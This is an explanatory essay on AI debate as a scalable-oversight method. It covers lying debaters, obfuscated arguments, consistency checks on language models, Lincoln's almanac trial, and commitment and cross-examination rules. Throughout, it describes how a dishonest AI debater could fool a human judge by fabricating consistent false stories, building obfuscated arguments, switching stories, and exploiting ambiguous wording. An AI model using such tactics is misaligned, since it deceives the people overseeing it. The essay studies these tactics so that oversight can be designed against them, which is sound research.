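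The same reasoning applies to written records. If Bob can ask the building's manager for any one page of the door log, Alice takes a risk whenever she misdescribes a page, even if the judge never reads one. Barnes and colleagues built this reasoning into their rules. When a debate ends because neither side has any objection left to dispute, they tell the judge to assume there are no further obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted.

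### Informal games and bad liars

People at OpenAI played the cat-and-dog game informally. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" when the players knew how to play, and both their paper and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* report that the honest debater usually won. Neither paper gives the number of games or a win rate, and Irving and colleagues left formal experiments to future work.

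The researchers had good reason to distrust these results, because people find it hard to lie quickly. A judge can ask each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the image as possible. The honest debater only has to describe the picture, while the liar has to invent details that fit together. This identifies the honest debater without deriving any consequences or checking any pixels. In their blog post about the game, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

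Slowing the judge down leaves other signs of lying, such as tone of voice and eye contact. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these signs. But a person may also lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying, and a transcript would not correct for that.

An AI debater might have none of these weaknesses. Before the first question, it could generate a complete false picture, with a cat in the puppy's place and the same wall behind it, and then describe that picture as fluently as it would the real one. The false picture would still differ from the photograph somewhere, so some pixels would expose it. But the honest debater would have to get the liar to describe one of those pixels, without any help from hesitation or inconsistency. The informal games provide very little evidence about how often that would work. They provide better evidence that ordinary players can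 find checkable consequences when the subject is as familiar as grass, ears and bricks.

### When both debaters know it is false

Finding a checkable consequence can be much harder when the subject is unfamiliar, even for a debater who knows everything the liar knows. An appendix to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contains a debate about how fast quantum computers can solve satisfiability, the problem of determining whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Both debaters knew quantum computing and privately believed the same answer. Red, the liar this time, claimed that a known algorithm solves the problem in about N² steps for N inputs. Blue said the time probably grows exponentially.

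Blue was sure that Red's algorithm could not work, but could not say which step was wrong. At one point Blue told the judge that knowing what to disagree with would require a calculation that Blue had not done, and the debate continued without it.

Blue found a usable consequence only after pressing Red for the exact rule by which the algorithm changes the computer's state. A quantum state gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and squaring an amplitude's size gives the probability of that outcome, so the squares have to add up to 1. Under Red's rule, each step takes a small amount from the amplitude of the starting state and adds the same amount to the amplitude of the solution. Say that the solution has amplitude 0.1 and the starting state has √0.99, or about 0.995. If a step moves 0.01 from one to the other, the probabilities add up to

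0.11² + 0.985² ≈ 0.98,

which is impossible. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and Blue used it to show that probabilities must always add up to 1.

Every judge in this debate correctly picked Blue. But the contradiction appeared shortly before the debate reached its length limit, so a slightly shorter debate might have ended without it. Blue also mistakenly added the small amount to the starting state's amplitude, where Red's rule subtracts it. The total is wrong with either sign, but nobody in the transcript mentions Blue's mistake.

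Irving and colleagues say that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the other cannot refute. They propose using the same trained network for both, which equalises ability, but lying and refuting may still differ in difficulty. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", so it would help an honest debater who doesn't know that the opponent is lying, but not one in Blue's position. Training could make lies even harder to refute, because if both debaters become honest, they may get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while.

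### Lies that cost less than their refutation

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example in which finding the flaw in a lie takes far more computation than telling it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, chosen to be very hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X except itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by moving X up and down to close in on a factor.

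If RSA-2048 were prime, no smaller number except 1 would divide it. This is a discriminating consequence, and a judge who had one of the factors could test it with a single division. But the honest debater has to find the factor first, which takes far more work than writing the two-sentence false claim.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this lie to succeed, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that showing a number is not prime is much easier than factoring it. By a theorem of Fermat's, dividing 2^(N−1) by an odd prime N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors (7 and 13). A computer can run the same test on a number with hundreds of digits almost instantly. A judge who accepts the theorem can therefore reject the liar's conclusion without finding the flaw in the liar's argument.

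Their greater concern is the obfuscated arguments problem, which involves long arguments with no obvious shortcut. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics puzzle they had been studying. To defend an answer, the debater looks for a supporting statement that is probably true if the answer is right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest person would say. The debater then defends that statement in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the argument contains a flaw, but neither debater knows where.

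A judge who treats silence as a concession will now be too confident that the argument is correct. If one step in a hundred is false and the honest debater can only guess which, the chance of naming it is 1%. With q = 0.01 in the formula above, silence should raise the judge's probability that the argument is correct from 50% to only about 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues admit that their rules did not allow for this, since an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

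The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, each had around 30 statements before it was half finished. The largest disagreement over any statement at the end of a branch was whether its probability was nearly 100% or 96%. If 25 statements each have an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%. A judge would therefore have to distinguish 96% from 100% repeatedly, on a subject they don't understand.

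One difficulty is that experts often know things they don't know how to demonstrate. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write a reasonably short argument that a layperson could check. An experienced debater may recognise a false claim from having seen hundreds of similar problems, but still have no consequence for the judge to check.

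But a conclusion can be easy to test even when the argument for it is obscure. One of the OpenAI puzzles asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, but a dishonest debater might produce a very long argument that it rises, with a mistake that nobody can find. A judge could float such an ice cube in a glass, mark the water level, and see that it hasn't changed after the ice melts.

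## Arithmetic, records and predictions as tests of a claim

Few disputed facts are easy to test directly, but many claims contain numbers, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject can check whether those numbers are consistent with each other.

### Twelve thousand patients in sixty beds

Take an invented case. Alice and Bob are debating how many inpatients a small hospital treated last year, and the hospital refuses to show anyone its admissions register. Alice says 12,000, and adds that they stayed five days on average. Bob points out that the hospital's licence allows it only 60 beds. Alice's patients would have needed

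12,000 × 5 = 60,000 bed-days,

where a bed-day is one patient in one bed for one day. But 60 beds provide only

60 × 365 = 21,900 bed-days

in a year, even if no bed is ever empty.

The judge doesn't need medical knowledge to follow this, but must accept a few assumptions, such as that patients don't share beds and that the hospital kept to its licence. Some of these may be slightly wrong. For example, the hospital might count both the day a patient arrives and the day they leave, recording a four-night stay as five days. Alice's patients would then have needed 48,000 bed-nights, which is still more than twice what the hospital had. If her figures had exceeded the limit by only 5%, the way the hospital counts days might have decided the dispute.

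Bob has refuted a combination of figures. The hospital can't have had 12,000 patients, an average stay of five days and 60 beds, but the multiplication doesn't identify the wrong number. Suppose the rules let Alice change her story. She can keep the 12,000 patients and say that she was mistaken about how long they stayed. The longest average stay that fits is

21,900 / 12,000 ≈ 1.8 days.

This is possible, since some hospitals mostly do minor surgery, but an average stay of 1.8 days requires every bed to be full every day of the year. If a fifth of the beds are empty on a typical day, the average falls to about 1.5 days. The hospital must also admit about 33 patients a day, so more than half of its beds get a new patient each day, and its laundry bills should reflect that turnover.

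The new figure also limits what kind of patients the hospital could have treated. Suppose both debaters accept that one patient in five had a major operation and stayed a week. Those 2,400 patients used 16,800 bed-days, which leaves 5,100 for the other 9,600, or about half a day each. Alice then has to say that most of the hospital's inpatients went home the same day. If the judge accepts that an inpatient is somebody who stays overnight, she can no longer defend her claim.

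But if no such patients exist and the laundry bills are enormous, Alice's second story may be true. Her only mistake would then have been the length of stay, and the judge would have been wrong to reject the 12,000 right after Bob's first multiplication.

### When the lie is small

Bob's multiplication would not have exposed a smaller lie. If Alice had said 4,200 patients when the true number was 3,000, an average stay of five days would have needed 21,000 bed-days, which is just within capacity.

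The prime-counting debate can catch lies of any size, including Alice's claim of two primes too many. The rule that a total must equal the sum of its parts never exposes her directly, because she can always choose parts that add up. She might correctly say that 41,538 of the primes are below 500,000 and put both extra primes in the upper half. But she has to put them somewhere to satisfy the rule, so the halving ends with her claiming that a particular number is prime when it isn't.

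The judge can settle this last claim by calculation. Irving and colleagues note that a computer can test whether an n-bit number is prime in polynomial time, while the best method they cite for counting all primes up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about a million billion steps for 100-bit numbers. The debate therefore replaces a calculation too long for the judge to do with one that takes almost no time.

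Bob can divide the hospital's year in the same way until the debaters disagree about how many patients arrived on a single day. This can catch a lie about even one patient, but only the register can settle the disagreement. Without the register, Bob can still compare the total with the number of beds, but that only catches big lies.

Debaters can dispute the mean of a large data set by dividing it into smaller and smaller groups, but Irving and colleagues point out that this requires a way of specifying the groups that the judge understands. The debaters also have to work out the mean of each group. A year of hospital patients can be divided by date, but it is less obvious how to divide a billion web pages.

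### Answers that contradict each other

Bob can also look for contradictions among Alice's statements. The more questions she answers about the hospital, the more chances she has to contradict herself. Researchers have used this idea to test AI systems whose individual answers nobody can verify.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on groups of questions whose true answers must satisfy a simple rule. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so the probability that it wins can't be higher than the probability that it survives. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

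One of the systems Fluri and colleagues tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a chess position doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle. They generated 200,000 such positions and had the program evaluate each in several orientations, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A beginner can see that two of these boards are equivalent, and so can tell that at least one evaluation is wrong when they differ, even without knowing which.

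They also tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now well out of date. They asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The sum of the two answers differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

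A deliberate search found these failures more often than random sampling did. In one version of the chess test, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions chosen by a search algorithm designed to find them. This is encouraging for debate, because an honest debater can choose which questions to ask.

Newer models contradict themselves less, at least in simple ways. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a rule called the law of total probability. In one of the test items, three newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how accurate each newspaper has been in the past. The model then answers several questions in separate conversations. It gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper, the Gazette, is careful rather than careless, and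 the probability of closure in each of these two cases. The correct answers fit together like this:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

The first product is the chance that the Gazette is careful times the chance of closure if it is careful. The second is the same calculation for a careless Gazette, and the two add up to the overall chance of closure. The direct answers of the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own versions of this sum by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

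Some of these gaps were noise. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, and the gaps for one model, GLM 5.3, mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much more of it persisted across wordings. A judge who hears a contradiction should therefore ask again in other words before giving the contradiction much weight.

Contradictions were probably easier to find in all of these experiments than they would be in a debate, because the models answered each question without seeing their other answers. A debater who can read the whole transcript can check that each new lie is consistent with the earlier ones.

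### Which answer is wrong?

A contradiction is most useful in a debate if Bob can show that the contested claim is the false half. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the contradiction alone doesn't show which half is false. A forecaster says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. This is impossible, because anyone who wins by five points also wins by one. The obvious compromise is to change both forecasts to 45%. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the compromise makes it wrong.

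One paper tested several ways of removing contradictions from the forecasts that a GPT-5.1 system with web search made on 1,587 questions about real events. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In the main comparison, two methods removed every contradiction. The one that changed the forecasts as little as possible improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, while the one that asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts made the score 4% worse.

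Their own method did better, improving the score by 9.3% even though it left some contradictions in place. It uses a small language model trained to read the reasoning behind each conflicting forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A contradiction seems to show where to look for an error, but we need the evidence behind each statement to decide which one to give up. Potash found that even a good rule of thumb for this is hard to find. When a model's direct answer differed widely from the sum of its parts, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

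### Being consistent and being right

People who contradict themselves less might also be right more often, and the same might be true of AI systems. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured this for forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They used ten consistency checks and scored each violation by how much money a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Republicans and the Democrats each a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for each party's ticket, which pays a dollar if that party wins. A gambler can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar.

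They then compared these scores with the forecasters' Brier scores on two sets of questions, one taken from forecasting websites and the other written by a language model from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency and inaccuracy go together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The results for some of the checks were as follows.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
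|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no more than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation depended a lot on the check. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, more accurate. Some of the correlation also exists because better models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, not much lower than the figures for all ten checks.

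Paleka and colleagues found that making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. They adjusted forecasts to pass a given check, which improved consistency on that check but not reliably on others. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Large failures on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on a check that reworded the question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training can have uneven effects too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting reduced a small model's violations of the "and" check by 75% but increased its violations of the negation check by 46%.

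A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues mention this example, but expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be much harder without a consistent picture of the world. That seems right, though a consistent picture can still be false. Potash could measure directly how accurate consistent answers were, because his questions had exact correct answers. Inconsistent answers had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of consistent ones. This is partly true by construction, since two answers that should be equal can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. But even when the models' answers agreed almost perfectly with each other, they were off by the equivalent of saying 55% or 60% when the right answer was 50%. Some of this error came from questions that used words like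 "usually", which different people would turn into different numbers.

A dishonest debater has even more freedom than a mistaken forecaster. Alice could invent a complete year for her hospital, with a plausible number of patients each day and a total of exactly 4,200. If her figures only have to agree with each other, Bob may never catch her, so he needs to check them against something she didn't write.

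### The moon at eleven o'clock

The best-known example of testing a story against an independent record is probably the murder trial *People v. Armstrong*. In May 1858, Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois, defended William "Duff" Armstrong, who had got into a drunken fight with Preston Metzker at a religious camp meeting (Clausing, 2020). The prosecution said Armstrong had hit Metzker on the head with a "slung-shot", a heavy weight on a short rope. Metzker rode home and died three days later.

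The main witness, Charles Allen, said he had seen Armstrong strike the blow. Nobody in the courtroom could check what Allen had seen, but Mental Floss' *How Abraham Lincoln Argued a Murder Trial* describes the details he added under Lincoln's questioning. He said he had been standing about 150 feet away at about 11 p.m. and could see by the light of the moon, which was high in the sky. Lincoln then produced an almanac for 1857, according to which the moon had nearly set by that hour. The jury acquitted Armstrong unanimously.

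Lincoln could check Allen's story directly against an almanac because Allen had volunteered a detail that anyone could look up. The Cleveland Civil War Roundtable's *Abraham Lincoln and the Case of the Altered Almanac* explains that the almanac put moonset at three minutes past midnight, about an hour after the fight. The sky turns 15 degrees an hour, so the moon can't have been more than about 15 degrees above the horizon at 11 p.m., and Allen was wrong about where it was.

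The almanac did not establish that the night was dark. The moon was well over half full and still up, and a low moon gives some light unless something blocks it. People who later looked up the date were surprised to find an almost full moon, and some concluded that Lincoln had used a fake almanac. The Cleveland Civil War Roundtable argues that he instead used a subtler tactic, changing how the jurors saw Allen's testimony. If they concluded that Allen could not have seen anything, they inferred more than the almanac showed.

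It also didn't show who hit Metzker. An honest witness might easily misremember the height of the moon eight months later. Suppose an honest witness would get it wrong one time in five, and a witness who hadn't seen the fight would get it wrong half the time. Allen's mistake is then only 2.5 times as likely if he hadn't seen the fight. That might be enough for reasonable doubt, which is all Lincoln needed, but a debate judge who has to decide what happened would want stronger evidence.

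We also can't be sure how much the almanac affected the verdict. Wheeler, in *Beyond the Moon*, lists two defence witnesses, one of them a doctor, and Clausing mentions a moving closing speech. Allen had also been a key witness in November 1857, when another jury convicted James Norris of manslaughter over the same death. Comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the almanac's effect, because the defendants were different and Norris's lawyer, William Walker, had help from Lincoln and Caleb Dilworth when he defended Armstrong.

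But the almanac was an excellent check in that neither side could fake it. Mental Floss reports that Lincoln had three copies and gave one each to the judge, the prosecutor and the jury. The prosecutor sent his assistant out to buy more, including some from other publishers, and they all agreed to within a minute or two. Astronomers can still calculate the moon's position, and they put moonset at 12:03 or 12:04 a.m. Texas State University's *Abraham Lincoln’s celestial connections revisited for bicentennial* (2009) credits the astronomer Donald Olson with clearing Lincoln of the forgery charge in 1990. A hospital's admissions register has none of these protections, and the hospital may hold the only copy.

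### Saying it beforehand

The publishers also printed the 1857 almanac before the fight, so unlike most record-keepers, they couldn't have adjusted its moon data to suit either side. A debater can gain some of the same credibility by predicting the result of a check before anyone carries it out.

In the hospital example, the judge can't see last year's register but can send somebody to count the patients who arrive next week. If this year is like the last, about 230 should arrive if Alice is right that the hospital takes 12,000 patients a year, and about 77 if Bob is right that the true figure is about 4,000. Random variation in a weekly count of 77 is typically around nine patients either way, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be hidden by chance.

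The count is much less useful if the debaters wait to hear it before saying what they expected. If 80 patients arrive, Alice can say it was a quiet week, or that the hospital has always been busier in winter. These explanations might be true, but if she had expected a quiet week, she could have said so in advance and predicted a lower number, and the judge could have chosen a better week.

A prediction also has to be narrow enough to be wrong. If Alice predicts "between 50 and 300", she will almost certainly be right, and so would Bob if he said the same. The judge should ask each debater for a range that would be unlikely if the other side's account were true.

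Predictions can also be about existing facts. For example, the debaters could predict what a sealed file contains, as long as they do so before the judge opens it. If both have already read the file, neither deserves credit for foresight, but the judge can still see who described it correctly.

### Waiting for the answer

When the event is in the future, the judge may have to wait a long time. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks from questions that resolve by the end of 2028, because consistency, unlike accuracy, can be measured immediately. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters in the meantime. But the correlations in the table come from questions that resolved in mid-2024, a few months ahead at most, so we don't know whether they hold for forecasts several years ahead.

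Delay is worse for training. AI systems learn to debate by playing many games and finding out who won each one. If the winner of a debate depends on what happens in 2028, the debaters learn nothing from it until then.

One solution is to test the two sides on an earlier outcome that they predict differently, although the result will be less reliable. Suppose Alice says that the traffic over a bridge will double in ten years, and Bob says that it will stay the same. Steady doubling means growth of about 7.2% a year, so their predictions already differ after one year. But if traffic also varies randomly, typically by about five percentage points a year, then a first year with exactly the growth Alice expects favours her by only about 2.8 to 1. Three such years would favour her by about 22 to 1, and ten by about 30,000 to 1, assuming that the random changes in different years are independent.

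This also assumes steady growth. If Alice thinks traffic will double because a new town will open in the eighth year, the judge learns nothing about who is right from the first seven years.

Another problem is that people act on predictions. Fluri and colleagues warn that their methods don't handle forecasts that influence their own outcomes. If a debater says that a bridge will collapse within a year, and the judge therefore closes it for repairs, the fact that it is still standing at the end of the year doesn't show that the debater was wrong.

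### Suspicious luck in a simulation

If waiting isn't possible, the debaters might simulate the future instead. Irving and colleagues show that halving also works for a very long simulation, as long as nothing in it is random. Alice gives the simulation's state at the end and at the halfway point, and the debaters keep dividing the simulation until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can work through.

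This fails if the simulation involves chance. A dishonest Alice can choose the random events herself, so that each step looks ordinary but the overall result is extremely unlikely. Suppose a simulation consists of 1,000 coin flips, and Alice says that 600 came up heads. The chance of getting at least that many is about one in seven billion. But if the debaters divide the sequence until they reach a single flip, the judge sees only one coin that landed heads, which happens half the time.

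Bob should look at the running count of heads instead. Irving and colleagues suggest that an honest debater could sometimes expose a false simulation by finding "a metric that evolves implausibly", meaning a quantity whose random ups and downs don't cancel out as they should. Heads and tails should stay roughly balanced, but in Alice's sequence heads pull steadily ahead.

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest simulation. If he examines 1,000 unrelated quantities, each with a one in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The judge can guard against this by making him name the quantity before the simulation runs, or by requiring a much less likely coincidence. A one in seven billion coincidence would still be remarkable after 1,000 attempts.

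Irving and colleagues doubt that an honest debater can always find a suspicious quantity. Suppose the question is whether it will rain in a certain town on a certain day next month, and it rains in 1% of honest runs of a weather simulation. Alice can run the simulation about 100 times and show the judge a run in which it rains. Its temperatures, winds and total rainfall will all look normal, because nothing about the run is unusual except that Alice picked it.

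Bob could reply with his own run in which the town stays dry. This is good evidence that one run can't settle the question. But if rain were 99% likely, a dishonest Bob could search for a run without rain in the same way, and the judge would again see one run with rain and one without.

Alternatively, the judge could fix all the random numbers in advance, as part of the question. Alice could then no longer pick numbers that favor her, and the method of dividing the simulation in half would work again. But the debaters would have to know exactly what outcome those numbers produce. Irving and colleagues think that practical AI systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially for chaotic systems, in which a tiny early change can alter everything that follows. They left open what a natural debate about a random simulation would look like.

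## Holding a debater to one version of the claim

Alice could make a weather simulation predict rain by running it many times and showing the judge only a run with rain. She can also try out many false stories and present only one. If the rules let her change her story during the debate, she can keep searching after the judge has started checking.

Suppose Alice says only that the committee met on 3 March. The judge checks the door log and finds no entries for its members, so Alice says they met in a café. The café's manager remembers no such group, so she says they met by phone. When the phone bill shows no call, she says they settled everything by email, which she counts as a meeting. Unlike the man with a dragon in his garage, who ended up with a claim that nobody could test, Alice always has a claim that the judge could test, but she replaces each version when a check refutes it.

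A judge who expects this should give the door log less weight from the start. When Alice's claim put the meeting in the offices, missing entries divided her odds by seven. Suppose instead the judge thinks that the committee, if it met, was equally likely to have met in the offices or elsewhere. If it met elsewhere, the members' cards would be in the log with the usual probability of 0.3. The probability of finding the entries if the committee met is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so missing entries divide her odds by only 0.7/0.4, or 1.75.

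*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes three ways an exchange of claims and excuses can end. A debater may contradict their own answer, contradict an earlier commitment, or say something specific enough for the judge to verify. A debater who can withdraw anything they have said can avoid all three.

### A thousand lies

Suppose Alice has 1,000 false stories to choose from, and each has a 50% chance of passing any given check, independently of the other checks and the other stories. After five checks, about

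1,000 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 31

stories survive. If Alice can switch, she adopts one of these and tells the judge that her claim has passed five tests. If she had to commit to one story without knowing the checks, it would survive all five with a probability of only 1/32, or about 3%.

Enough checks defeat switching too. After fifteen, the expected number of surviving stories is 1,000 × (1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 0.03, so Alice has about a 3% chance of having any story left, about the same as a committed liar has after five checks. Switching among 1,000 stories therefore lets her face about ten more checks with the same chance of surviving, and each doubling of the number of stories adds one more.

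A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up compares this to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions. The first player can cheat by changing the word whenever the questions get close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far.

The calculation probably exaggerates how well Alice would do in one respect, because similar lies tend to fail together. If 900 of her stories put the meeting in the offices, the door log may refute all 900. The calculation also treats the checks as random, whereas Bob can choose them. If Alice has committed to a story, he needs only one check that the story fails, but otherwise he needs checks that together refute every story she might tell.

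Commitment helps much less if Alice can predict the checks. If she knows all five, she can find one of the 31 stories that pass them all before the debate and commit to it. If she knows only three, she can pick from about 125 stories that pass those three, and her pick has a 1/4 chance of passing the other two. So if Alice knows that Bob always asks for the door log, she will say from the start that the committee met in a café. Bob then needs to check a consequence of the café story that she didn't think of.

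An honest debater can usually commit safely to one version of a claim, because the true story passes every check that works properly. But honest people don't always know the details. If Bob knows that a meeting took place but wrongly guesses that it was in the offices, a rule against changing his story could make him lose a debate he deserves to win.

### Four or six pixels of a handwritten digit

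In 2018, Irving and colleagues measured the effect of commitment in an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge saw only a few pixels.

The judge was a small image-recognition network. The researchers trained it in advance to identify digits from either four or six pixels, chosen at random from those that weren't completely black (the digits are white on black). It identified 48.2% of digits correctly from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

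In the version with commitment, each debater first named a digit, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge scored every digit from 0 to 9, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. In the version without commitment, the liar never had to name a digit and won if the judge gave any wrong digit the highest score.

The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search instead of using trained networks of their own. This method tries many possible continuations of a game and spends more trials on the promising ones. The search ran 10,000 trials per move, using the judge's network to determine who would win each continuation, and then played the move it had tried most often.

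The researchers gave the committed liar a choice of lies by playing a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counting the image as a win for the liar if it won any of those games. They averaged over three searches for each lie so that the liar would not benefit from random noise.

| Pixels | Who moved first | Honest wins without commitment | Honest wins with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
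| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment raised the honest debater's mean win rate by about 25 percentage points in four-pixel games and 14 points in six-pixel games. It helped more than two extra pixels did, since the honest debater won 85.2% of four-pixel games with commitment and only 74.4% of six-pixel games without it.

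The liar could use the best of nine lies in both versions, so the comparison is fairly clean. The versions differed in whether the honest debater knew which lie to refute. Without commitment, the honest debater had to reveal pixels that made the true digit beat all nine others at once. With commitment, they only needed pixels that distinguished, for example, a 4 from a 9. Irving and colleagues similarly explain that declaring the argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover.

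Committed liars did best when the judge couldn't check the false consequences of their lie. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could only reveal pixels that weren't black. If a 5 were really an 8, there would be white in the gap on its lower left. An honest debater could have refuted the lie by showing that this gap was black, but the rules didn't allow it.

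The experiment is eight years old and tested a very simple kind of debate. The debaters could not fake a pixel or argue about what it meant, so everything the judge saw was true. The claim "9" also has only one meaning in a game about digits, while most claims in ordinary language are easier to reinterpret.

### The iceberg's displacement

Barnes and colleagues tried making debaters commit to specific claims in their physics debates, but dishonest debaters often avoided being held to those claims by reinterpreting the words. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

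To see what is wrong with this, suppose the iceberg consists of 1,000 litres of ice, weighing 900 kilograms, around a 500-litre bubble that is entirely below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 900 litres of the iceberg are under water, including the 500-litre bubble and 400 litres of ice. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice still weighs 900 kilograms, but now 900 litres of ice are under water.

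"The iceberg's displacement" can therefore mean two things:

- If it means the volume of ice below the waterline, it rises from 400 litres to 900. But the water doesn't spill over, because the extra ice only makes up for the lost air.
- If it means the volume of ice and air together, an increase would raise the water level. But there is no increase, since the volume is 900 litres both before and after.

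The dishonest argument works only if the displacement increases and the increase makes the water spill. Each step is true under one of these meanings of "displacement", but neither meaning makes both steps true. If Bob disputes the increase, Alice says she meant only the ice, and if he disputes the spilling, she says she meant the ice and the air.

Bob could ask her what she means before choosing a step to attack, or explain to the judge that the meaning she used to defend one step makes the other step false. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and judges found it hard to follow explanations that depended on several steps at once. Barnes and colleagues list other possible meanings of the same phrase, including the displacement of air as well as water, and expect the problem to get much worse with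 concepts that judges don't know.

The judge also can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters do it too.

### Questioning the opponent's copies

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. People can't copy themselves, but AI systems can run many times from the same starting point, so Bob can question copies of Alice that don't know what has happened in the debate since she made her claim. It works like this:

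1. Alice makes her argument about the iceberg.
2. Bob picks a statement from it and writes a question of at most 200 characters, such as "Does 'displacement' cover the ice and the air, or only the ice?"
3. The system running the debate makes a copy of Alice as she was just after writing that statement. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can repeat this a moderate number of times, perhaps ten. The copies can't communicate with each other.
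5. Bob decides which step to attack, and can show the judge any one of the answers.

If the copies usually say "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from the increase to the spill, but if they usually say "the ice and the air", he attacks the increase. Alice can't adapt her answer to his plan, because the copies answer before he has revealed it. If she changes her meaning later, he can quote a copy's answer against her. The judge only has to read the answer Bob quotes, so his other questions don't take up the judge's time.

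This is easy to do with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either running several copies or removing the later messages from the text a single model sees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking the opponent to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

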